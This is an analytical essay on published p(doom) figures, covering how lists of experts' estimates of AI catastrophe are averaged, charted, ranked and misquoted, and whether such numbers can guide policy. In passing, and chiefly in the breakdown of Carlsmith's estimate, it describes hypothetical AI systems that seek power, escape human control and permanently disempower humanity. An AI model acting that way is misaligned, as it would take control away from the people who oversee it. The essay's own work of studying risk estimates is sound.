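The average depends heavily on the mix of people. The 14 AI safety researchers and advocates on the list have a median of 77.5%, and the other 25 people have a median of 10%. The overall median of 17.5% is far below the first group's and mostly reflects how many people from each group the editors happened to add.

The median can change even when nobody changes their estimate. If the editors added ten more safety researchers who all gave 75%, the median would rise from 17.5% to 50%. If they instead added ten typical superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, at 0.38% each, it would fall to 10%.

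The people on the list aren't all experts. They also weren't all estimating the same outcome by the same date, so the average of their estimates isn't the probability of any single event.

The median of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey summarizes how a known group of researchers answered a fixed question, whether or not they were right. Shendruk rejects all averaging, arguing of the 2022 tournament that combining the experts' forecasts is "just turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". This is too harsh on surveys. An average of Wikipedia's list is less informative than a survey median, because the 39 people on it don't represent any larger group.

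### What disappears in an average

The mean is 34.4%, but nobody's midpoint is between 27.5% and 50%. The only entries that include 34% are wide ranges such as 5–50% and open-ended figures such as ">10%".

Of the 39 people, 21 are at 20% or below, ten are at 70% or above, and eight are in between. Five of those eight are there only because we took the midpoint of a very wide range. Three gave 5–50%, which we counted as 27.5%, and two are listed at 10–90%, which we counted as 50%. The other three, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Emad Mostaque, have entries of 50%.

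The list has a large group of people who think doom is unlikely but possible, a smaller group who expect it, and a few who think it is almost impossible. Someone who saw only "34%" might think the 39 people broadly agree that the risk is about one in three.

An average also leaves out what people think will happen. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* (1996) about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been of little use to the company. Similarly, a government that knew the true probability of doom would still need to know whether to prepare for engineered viruses, a coup or a rogue AI.

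### Linear and logarithmic scales

A chart avoids some of these problems because readers can see every entry, but its scale determines which differences they notice.

A chart with a linear scale from 0% to 100% makes people with very low estimates look as if they agree. If the chart were one metre wide, LeCun's 0.01% would be a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, too close to tell apart from Andreessen's 0%. The developer known as 15 gives a limit of 1%, a hundred times as high as LeCun's, but it would be only a centimetre from the edge.

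A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios. If the chart runs from 0.01% to 100%, each tenfold increase takes up 25 centimetres:

- LeCun (0.01%) is at the left edge.
- 15 (1%) is at 50 cm.
- Evan Hubinger (10%) is at 75 cm.
- Christiano (50%) is at about 92 cm.
- Roman Yampolskiy (99.9% or more) is at the right edge.

Now the low estimates are easy to tell apart, but the high ones are crowded together. Christiano, who thinks doom is as likely as not, is less than eight centimetres from Yampolskiy, who thinks it is almost certain. The gap between LeCun and 15, who both think doom is very unlikely, is more than six times as wide.

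Neither scale can separate Yampolskiy's two figures, 99.9% and 99.999999%, though the first implies that humanity has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving and the second implies one in 100 million.

A scale based on the logarithm of the odds would show the difference, because it gives more room to both ends of the chart. A probability of 99.9% is odds of 999 to 1 in favour, and 0.01% is odds of 9,999 to 1 against. But if the scale ran from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's higher figure, everything from 10% to 90%, including 26 of the 39 midpoints, would be squeezed into about 16 centimetres of the metre-long chart.

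Logarithmic scales also can't show zero, because you never reach it by repeatedly dividing a number by ten. Shendruk's chart of the tournament forecasts uses a "pseudo-log" scale, which is roughly linear near zero and logarithmic further up, so it can include people who answered 0% and still give plenty of space to the range from 1% to 10%.

LeCun's entry is a particular problem on a logarithmic chart. Replacing the 0.01% with Toby Ord's asteroid estimate of one in a million, which fits LeCun's comparison better, would move the entry another 50 centimetres to the left, though the change wouldn't be visible on a linear chart.

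*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a Simon Fraser University chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, keeps the linear scale but includes some information that a column of numbers lacks. It shows ranges as ranges, flags people who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced AI, and groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI will be enough, from "tractable" to "near-certain". The grouping shows readers a reason for the disagreement, but they have to trust the compilers' judgement about each person's reasoning, which is harder to check than a number.

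Doom or Bloom, a website that invites visitors to map their own views of AI, places public figures between those two words instead of ranking them by percentage. It can therefore include people such as the linguist Emily M. Bender and the technology critic Ed Zitron, who aren't on Wikipedia's list. But a position between "doom" and "bloom" is even vaguer than a p(doom).

### How PauseAI arranges its page

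PauseAI's 2026 page ranks people's estimates alongside other risks, starting with the highest figure, so readers first see Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the risk from ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette. LeCun is second from the end, just above the yearly risk of a shark attack.

The order used to be reversed. Two preview builds from 2024 (test copies of a website made before a change is published) both start with LeCun, and the later one ends with Yampolskiy. The public may never have seen either version in exactly that form, but *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a page from the French sister organisation Pause IA, has the same order as the later build.

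Starting with the highest figure is normal for a ranking, and PauseAI doesn't hide the low ones. But anyone who reads only the first few lines will get a very different impression from the two versions. Wikipedia largely avoids the problem by sorting people by surname, which puts LeCun between Connor Leahy and Shane Legg.

A ranking also has to give each person a single place, even if they gave a range. Karnofsky and Leike, both entered on Wikipedia as 10–90%, are listed on either side of Mostaque, who gave 50%. A reader would reasonably conclude that all three think doom is about as likely as not.

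PauseAI's earlier preview build had useful notes that are missing from the 2026 page. They explained that Vitalik Buterin's figure was specifically for an AI takeover, Hinton's was for extinction within 30 years if AI was unregulated, and Christiano's 50% was a cumulative risk once AI reaches human level. The 2026 page has a different note for Hinton and none for the other two. Its general warning about definitions and time horizons is correct but, unlike the old notes, doesn't show which entries it applies to.

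Short notes can be mistranslated too. PauseAI's list includes its founder, Joep Meindertsma, with a note that the "remaining 60%" of his estimate consists largely of "we can pause". He evidently puts doom at 40% and thinks a pause is the main way to avoid it. In the French version, the remaining 60% "considèrent" (believe) that we can pause, as if 60% of people in a poll held that view. The French title also describes the list as a ranking of scientists, but it includes Elon Musk, Lina Khan and the blogger Scott Alexander.

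Below the ranking, PauseAI tells readers that "however high your p(doom) is", they probably agree that AI companies shouldn't gamble with our future, and asks them to join. The argument has some force, because someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at only 2% can still object to a company taking that chance without asking. PauseAI therefore doesn't need its readers to accept Yudkowsky's number, but then it isn't clear why they need to read a ranking first. The appeal also doesn't work for everyone on the page, since LeCun thinks the risk is negligible.

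The earlier version of PauseAI's page instead ended by asking readers "What about yours?" and offering an app to help them think about how likely various outcomes were, next to the link for joining. This is closer to Michael Aird's blank spreadsheet, although PauseAI asked only after showing readers other people's estimates.

### Russian roulette, sharks and Boeing

PauseAI's page includes five other risks in its ranking of people's p(doom) estimates. From most to least dangerous, they are ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping (parachuting from buildings and cliffs) and a shark attack.

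The positions of the two Russian roulette entries in the ranking make sense. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, a single pull has a one in six chance of killing you, or 16.7%, which is between Amodei's and Khan's estimates. If you spin the cylinder before each pull, the risk of dying within ten pulls is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%, which is between Yudkowsky's and Hendrycks's estimates.

PauseAI gives no reason for the comparisons, but there is a good case for them. Most people have little feeling for what a 17% chance of death means, and nearly everyone understands Russian roulette. The comparison also fits the meaning of a subjective probability, since someone who sincerely gives doom a one in six chance should consider it exactly as likely as getting the loaded chamber. Anyone who is horrified by the revolver but unmoved by the 17% probably hasn't taken the number seriously. If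 anything, the comparison understates the stakes, because Russian roulette kills only one person, who chose to take the risk.

The objection is that the two kinds of number rest on very different evidence. We can count the chambers in a revolver, and hospitals keep records of gunshot wounds. Shendruk makes the same contrast with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a century of safety data. When both kinds of number appear in one ranking, the measurements can make the guesses look more credible. Hinton appears between the gunshot wound and the single trigger pull, though he calls such estimates wild guesses.

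The time periods don't match either. The shark and BASE-jumping figures cover one year, but most people's p(doom) covers a much longer period or has no deadline. The choice of hazards also affects the mood of the page, since three of the five involve a gun. Rolling a five with a fair die also has a one in six chance, and would have explained the number just as well without being frightening.

In September 2026, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to make it safe. The comparison fits Hubinger's statement quite closely, including the focus on future products and the lack of a plan.

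The basis for the number is again weak. If someone at Boeing put a risk at 10%, we would expect test results and accident records behind it. Axios points out that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

If Boeing's head of safety could only guess how risky a plane was, regulators wouldn't let it carry passengers until somebody knew more. The aircraft comparison is therefore poor evidence that the risk from AI is 10%, but a much better argument for requiring AI companies to show that their systems are safe.

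Numbers can also mislead because of what is next to them. Scribner's article about how AI could kill us all includes a bar chart of experts' estimates of how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. Dangerous AI capabilities rank highest, at 21.5%, and false information lowest, at 12.8%. A reader who has just seen the headline could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction by 2030. The experts must have been judging something much broader, since they gave false information 12.8%.

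### How readers respond to the numbers

No experiment seems to have tested how seeing a list of named people's p(doom) estimates affects readers' beliefs, but a few studies have tested something similar.

The closest study is an informal one by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). They asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered the question again. About 570 people took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the main round.

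In the main round, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% went up and 15% went down. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates, behind even a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

A simple explanation for this result is that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. Before reading anything, participants gave a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so for many of them the experts' figure was a reason to worry less. If this is right, Yudkowsky's 95% might well have raised their estimates. A reader who commented on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested testing this with figures from Hinton, Bengio and Musk, and with LeCun's for comparison.

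The result is also fragile. If the 500 people were divided evenly, only about 45 read the argument from expert opinion. AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy".

In the first round, the arguments came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When Grace and Young took the counterarguments out, estimates went up overall, so the counterarguments may have reassured people. A list that includes LeCun and Andreessen might reassure readers in a similar way, although it gives only a low percentage beside each name, without the reasons a counterargument would provide.

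People also gave lower estimates when they had to choose from buttons that included "<1%" and "1–5%" than when they used a slider or typed a number. Young thought the buttons made low answers seem more acceptable. A list might do the same for high answers, since ten of the 39 people on Wikipedia's list are at 70% or above.

Compilers also have to choose between printing "0.1%" and "1 in 1,000". One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) remarked that the first feels low and the second feels high, although they are the same number. Estimates of extinction fell about a millionfold in the institute's public survey, but this doesn't show which format is better, because the survey's examples of rare events may have caused much of the drop. An institute employee replied to the reader that the size of the effect had surprised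 the staff, and expected it to be smaller for experts and superforecasters.

The institute's tournament is better evidence of how people respond to visible disagreement. Participants could earn money for persuading others, yet the institute reports that few of them changed their minds. One participant blamed the format, saying that slow written comments under a forecast are a poor way to argue about something so complicated. A p(doom) list is even worse for this because it contains no arguments. But the participants were unusually well informed, and ordinary readers might be easier to sway.

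The Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the same people about AI risk before and after an event, and 89 completed both rounds. Between the two rounds, they heard a talk, a discussion between two sides and questions from the audience, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a number alone.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed made them more aware of the agreement, which in turn increased their support for AI research. The effect may not carry over to p(doom) lists, because those messages were about beneficial AI and a p(doom) list shows people disagreeing about a danger.

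Admitting uncertainty can also affect trust. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this effect depends on what people already think. They expected people to trust evidence for their own view less if told it was uncertain. If they are right and the same applies to p(doom) lists, PauseAI's warning about definitions would reduce trust more among readers who are already worried than among sceptics.

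Even if a list alarms people, they may not act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. Among other reasons, they suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have nothing in their own lives to relate extinction to. PauseAI's revolver might help with the second problem, but it surely makes the first one worse. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, ten months after that paper, showed that a warning about extinction can reach an enormous audience within days, but view counts don't show whether those readers joined a campaign or wrote to a politician.

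## Whether a list shows consensus or counts as evidence

People use p(doom) lists to back up three different claims:

- Some well-informed people are worried about AI.
- Experts agree that AI is dangerous.
- The chance of doom is about 10%, or whatever figure the list seems to point to.

One sincere entry from someone who knows the field is enough to prove that some informed people are worried. A list can show that experts agree only if it is a fair sample of experts, and it can show how large the risk is only if there is some reason to think that anybody can estimate it.

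People can easily talk past each other by arguing about different claims. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's 10% figure as "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*), so he was defending the worry rather than the number Huang had attacked. But Hinton added that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That comparison depends on the number, because people would board a bus with a one in a million chance of crashing.

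### Proving that some experts are worried

A few well-chosen names are enough to show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that people have often assumed nobody in the field does. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes eleven AI scientists and engineers. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Stuart Russell, give no percentage, but their quotations express worry as clearly as the others do. Yann LeCun appears only in brackets, as the person who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Omitting his view does no harm if the aim is to show that some leading researchers are worried, because Hinton and Bengio are worried whether or not he is.

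The publishers then ask readers to treat the numbers as "experts throughout the field reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency". This is a claim about the whole field, and a page that quotes only two of those three prizewinners can't support it. The publishers make no claim about the size of the risk. They warn that people's p(doom) numbers may be nowhere near reality, and argue that even 5% would justify shutting the field down.

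### Do company insiders gain from frightening numbers?

A list shows that the people on it are worried only if they mean what they say. An executive who warns that a product could end the world is also advertising how powerful it is. Huang has suggested that some talk of doom is meant to bring business to the cybersecurity industry. Harford says people often make predictions to get attention, and complains that the "AI merchants" now have it, drawing it away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

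Anthropic's sale of shares to the public strengthened the suspicion. Kennedy (2026) joked in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that if the AI bubble bursts, the company's new investors can't complain that Dario Amodei didn't warn them.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before the sale, he wrote that his colleagues' fear was not a marketing stunt and that many of them sounded calmer in the press than in private. He was giving up his job, so he had less reason than most to promote the company.

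On Wikipedia's list, the ten founders, executives and investors have a median of 13.5%, using the midpoints of ranges, and the other 29 people have a median of 27.5%. If executives exaggerated to sell their products, we might expect their figures to be higher than other people's. Moving Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, who work at Anthropic, into the first group changes neither median. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis count as 0% here, but leaving them out only raises the median of the original ten to about 16%.

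The alarming figures on the list don't come mainly from people with AI companies to promote. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google in 2023. An individual executive could still exaggerate, for example by telling a journalist 15% while privately believing 1%.

Other people gain from playing the risk down. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lose a great deal if frightened governments limited AI. An incentive is a good reason to look for estimates from people who don't share it, but we can't work out from it whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

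### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

The best-known claim of agreement is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces this claim to the technology campaigner Tristan Harris and to Max Tegmark, an AI safety advocate who repeated it in Time. Both were describing an AI Impacts survey. Grace (2022) published its first results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* on 4 August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT came out.

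AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them replied. It asked some of them how likely humans were to lose control of advanced AI and so cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10%, so about half of those people gave at least 10%.

The slogan lost several things on the way:

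- Harris turned 162 survey answers into the opinion of "AI researchers" in general.
- Harris and Tegmark both dropped disempowerment, so an outcome that people might survive became extinction.
- Tegmark also dropped the loss of control and wrote about AI causing extinction in any way. AI Impacts had put a broader question like that to other respondents, and their median was 5%.

The article wrongly reports a response rate of 4%, which it gets by dividing 162 by 4,271. This treats almost everyone as having refused to answer, but AI Impacts picks at random who sees each version of a question. In the 2023 survey, respondents answered, on average, 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. The fair response rate for 2022 is therefore about 17%, the share of people who replied to the survey at all.

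A better criticism is that 162 people is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the share giving at least 10% could easily be off by eight percentage points. But when AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, 51% of the 661 people who answered gave at least 10%, which supports the earlier figure of "half".

Reports of the 2023 results introduced new errors. IFLScience calls 5% the mean prediction, but it was the median, and the mean was about three times as high. It also quotes the researchers as writing that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance. This must mean "at least 10 percent", because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

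People can also misread a median as more reassuring than it is. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

An accurate version of the slogan would be that in 2023, between 41% and 51% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, depending on how the question was worded. This is alarming, but it isn't a consensus, because roughly half gave a lower chance. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave a 0% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction.

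### What experts do agree on

Hinton told CBS that experts would agree that the chance of AI taking over is somewhere between 1% and 99%, Fortune reported. Some people's estimates fall outside even that range. Marc Andreessen, Grady Booch, LeCun and the developer known as 15 are all below 1%, and Roman Yampolskiy is above 99%.

The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three of them said no. Five people are too few to represent a field, and a yes or no doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is. Someone who gives it a 2% chance might answer either way.

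A joint statement is better evidence of agreement than a list of numbers, because everyone who signs it accepts the same wording. In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All eleven people quoted in If Anyone Builds It signed, according to the book, including Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, whose estimate was 20%, and Dan Hendrycks, whose estimate was more than 80%. They agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, but their estimates of its size differed widely.

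In October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. The signatures don't show how many people read the letter and refused to sign it.

### Ten opinions or one?

A list should change a reader's mind more if the people on it reached their views separately. Suppose a reader gives doom a 2% chance, which is odds of 1 to 49, and then learns that an expert is alarmed. If the reader believes experts are twice as likely to be alarmed when doom is coming as when it isn't, the reader should double the odds to 2 to 49, or about 4%.

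A list of ten alarmed experts doesn't show whether they reached their views independently, which greatly affects how much the reader should update. For example, a reader might start at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and double the odds for each expert who became alarmed independently. If all ten did, the odds become 1,024 to 49, or about 95%. If nine of them simply trusted the tenth, the reader should double the odds only once, to about 4%. The doubling is an invented number, used here only to illustrate the difference.

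The people on real lists are somewhere in between. They know each other and read the same books, and many had seen other people's estimates before giving their own.

Leike's entry of 10–90% repeats a range that his interviewer gave first. *If Anyone Builds It* prints the exchange, which the Wikipedia table leaves out. The interviewer said they hadn't spent much time on the question and guessed that their own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." He accepted the range as his own, so his entry can stay on the list with the exchange in a note. But we don't know what he would have answered if he had spoken first.

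Hinton has been unusually open about deferring to other people. In 2024 he explained that his independent impression of the risk was more than 50%, but that he usually gives 10–20% because others think it is lower.

Both of Hinton's figures are honest, but they have different uses. The 10–20% figure is the one to use for what he would act on. The figure above 50% is better for combining his judgement with other people's, because the lower one already takes their views into account. If a compiler averages Hinton's 10–20% with LeCun's estimate, and LeCun is one of the people Hinton had in mind, the average counts LeCun's view twice.

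Hinton seems to have deferred a lot to other people. If the people he was thinking of averaged 10%, then in moving from 50% to 15% he gave his own reasoning only one eighth of the weight (⅛ × 50% + ⅞ × 10% = 15%). His entry would then mostly reflect their views.

If Anyone Builds It quotes only the figure above 50% and labels it his personal estimate. Most news stories give only 10–20%. A reader who finds both will probably suspect a mistake.

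Deference also gives the first people to speak too much influence. Suppose four people privately believe 10%, 50%, 50% and 50%, and announce their figures in that order. Each person after the first gives half the weight to their own view and half to the average of the figures already announced:

| Person | Private view | Announced figure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 50% | 30% |
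| Third | 50% | 35% |
| Fourth | 50% | 37.5% |

The private views average 40%, but the announced figures average about 28%. The first speaker's view should have a quarter of the weight in the average, but it has 55%. If the first speaker had been the only pessimist, the average would have been too high. The last three people also seem to have reached similar figures separately, which might make a reader more confident in the result.

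### What can stand behind a number

A figure is more useful if a reader can see how the person got it. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 is the most detailed example. The table below shows how each of his six steps lowers the running product:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that plans and acts strategically is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
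| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering every step by ten percentage points reduces the product to 1.6%, while raising every step by ten points, capping the last at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. Few people could tell whether step three should be 40% or 50%, so nobody should take the 5% as precise.

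Readers can use Carlsmith's six steps to find where they disagree with him. Someone who accepts every step except the third, and thinks safe AI is 80% likely to be much harder to build, doubles his estimate to about 10%. The method doesn't force anyone towards a particular number. Soares got 77% from the same steps, a geometric mean of about 96% per step, compared with about 61% for Carlsmith. According to AI Impacts, Carlsmith's model was also used by Eli Lifland, a forecaster who gives a 35% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century.

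Another problem with multiplying uncertain steps is that averages mislead when the uncertainty in each step is very wide, as Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates uses a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

If a model has two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 2% or 50%, the four equally likely combinations give products of 0.04%, 1%, 1% and 25%. The average is about 6.8%, but in three of the four cases the risk is 1% or less. Bates is right that such an average poorly describes the most likely world. But someone who can't tell which case is true should still bet as if the risk were 6.8%, because it might be the 25% case.

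Peter Wildeford reached his 25.2% by adding up scenarios instead of multiplying steps. Readers can check this breakdown in ways they couldn't check a bare percentage. For example, his thirteen scenarios add up to 100.5%, presumably because of rounding. AI Impacts' table gives 22% for Wildeford in the same year, so one of the two figures must be out of date or wrong.

Readers can also use the breakdown to answer questions that Wildeford didn't directly address. He gave a 22% chance that nobody develops very capable AI this century. If somebody does, his figures imply a chance of AI catastrophe of about 25.2 ÷ 78.5, or 32%.

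Each step added to a chain like Carlsmith's can only lower the final probability, while each disaster added to a list like Wildeford's can only raise the total probability. Someone who breaks a question down very finely may therefore get a low number with the first method and a high number with the second, without learning anything new about AI.

Bengio's 20% comes from a rougher multiplication, in which a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade implies about 40% for everything else combined. Even this breakdown lets readers substitute their own numbers. A reader who now thinks human-level AI is 90% likely within that decade, and accepts the rest, gets 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. That is the reader's estimate, not Bengio's, but the reader couldn't have calculated it from the 20% alone.

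Krakovna's 20% looks like the same kind of estimate in a list, but she gave it "off the top of my head" when an interviewer asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. Readers can't examine her assumptions or update them, so the two estimates deserve different weight as evidence, even if hers happens to be closer to the truth.

Hinton's 10% has no published calculation behind it. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes an earlier interview in which he joked that the chance was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". By August 2026 he was giving 10–20% and calling all such estimates wild guesses.

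A wild guess can still rule some answers out. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed not unreasonable, that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1% (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, 2026, a Chinese report on the interview). He thinks 1% is wrong, though he probably couldn't defend 10% against 20%.

### The case that nobody can know

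Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his former doctoral student, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use any p(doom) estimates. They don't mind researchers or companies making such estimates. But they think that a government owes people a good explanation before it restricts what they can do, and that nobody can explain a p(doom) well enough. They consider three kinds of support a forecaster could offer.

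There are no past extinctions from AI to count, so people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Harm from existing AI doesn't settle the matter either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

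Astronomers have a theory that lets them estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit. Thousands of observed small impacts show how impacts become rarer as the objects get bigger, and nuclear tests help them estimate how large an explosion would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has comparable equations for technological progress or for how governments will behave.

People trust some forecasters because of their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that exaggerating rare risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods.

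Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the scoring problem with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and forecasts it. G knows it too but never forecasts below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one in a million chance. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of beating G under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

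These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference in their scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration of rare risks is hard but possible to detect. The objection that skill may not carry over to AI is stronger, because answers to a thousand questions about floods and coups might show little about who understands superintelligence.

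The AI forecasting project that Harford describes could help a little, because it also covers smaller disasters caused by AI, starting at a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will find out whether those forecasts were right. The results might suggest which forecasters to trust on larger disasters, though a billion-pound fraud is very different from an AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the extent of disagreement among informed people. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish on a chart of the results. These estimates differed by at least a factor of 100 after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

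They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, so it is safer to guess high. And when a tournament rewards people for predicting each other's answers, a published median gives everyone an obvious number to copy next time, so estimates might converge without anyone having learned anything.

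### If nobody can know, is the risk low?

Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, replied soon afterwards in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). He accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This is unfair, because they accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. They object that these particular probabilities are too poorly supported to justify a law.

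A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. The two want governments to choose policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know this if the risk is so difficult to estimate.

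Biases could also lower the estimates. Hinton lowered his public figure because other people were less worried, and Coxon describes senior researchers who play down their fears in the press. Someone who has never thought about the subject might assume the world will carry on because it always has.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why people might underestimate the risk. They find these less convincing and leave them out, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to prove their case. That is a reasonable view about who should justify a law, but it isn't a reason to believe the risk is low, so a reader who only wants to know how worried to be has to consider both kinds of bias.

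In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends giving probabilities for long-run and unique events. She argues that they make people accountable, because we can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they support forecasts of what AI will be able to do. We don't yet know whether people who are good at predicting progress are also good at predicting doom.

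Grace's more basic defence, in AI Impacts' FAQ, is that every decision about AI is already a bet on the future. A government that leaves AI alone is guessing that the risk is acceptable, even if no official writes down a number. Grace prefers the open guesses of many informed people to the hidden guesses of a few, but calls the open guesses rough estimates that should lead to further study, not figures to act on exactly.

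### About one bit

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, would prefer experts to give no number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that when someone with a title like "alignment science lead" gives 10%, the public assumes it is an expert estimate based on evidence. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work with. Gold points out that Hubinger left university only in 2019, and thinks that Hubinger and Coxon lack broad experience of how complex systems fail.

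The point about experience doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio, who have worked on AI for decades and give similar or higher figures. The point about evidence applies to nearly everyone on a list, including people who are sure nothing will go wrong. Gold wants researchers to warn people in words instead of giving numbers. But one researcher might call a 1% risk "serious" and another might use the same word for 60%, and readers couldn't tell the difference without the numbers.

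In 2026 Shapira defended asking people for their p(doom), in reply to a forum post that attacked the term. He agreed that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. But he said more than a third of his guests don't accept that the answer is between 10% and 90%, and he finds it helpful to know this at the start. He estimated that the question yields about one bit of useful information.

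A bit is the amount of information you get from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If exactly a third of guests are outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside it gives you 0.92 bits, so his estimate is very close.

His example was a debate between Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Shapira found it much clearer once Tegmark had given a p(doom) of more than 90% and Ball one of less than 0.1%, because he thought those numbers explained most of their disagreement over policy. This seems right as far as it goes, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who gives that less than one chance in a thousand are unlikely to want the same laws.

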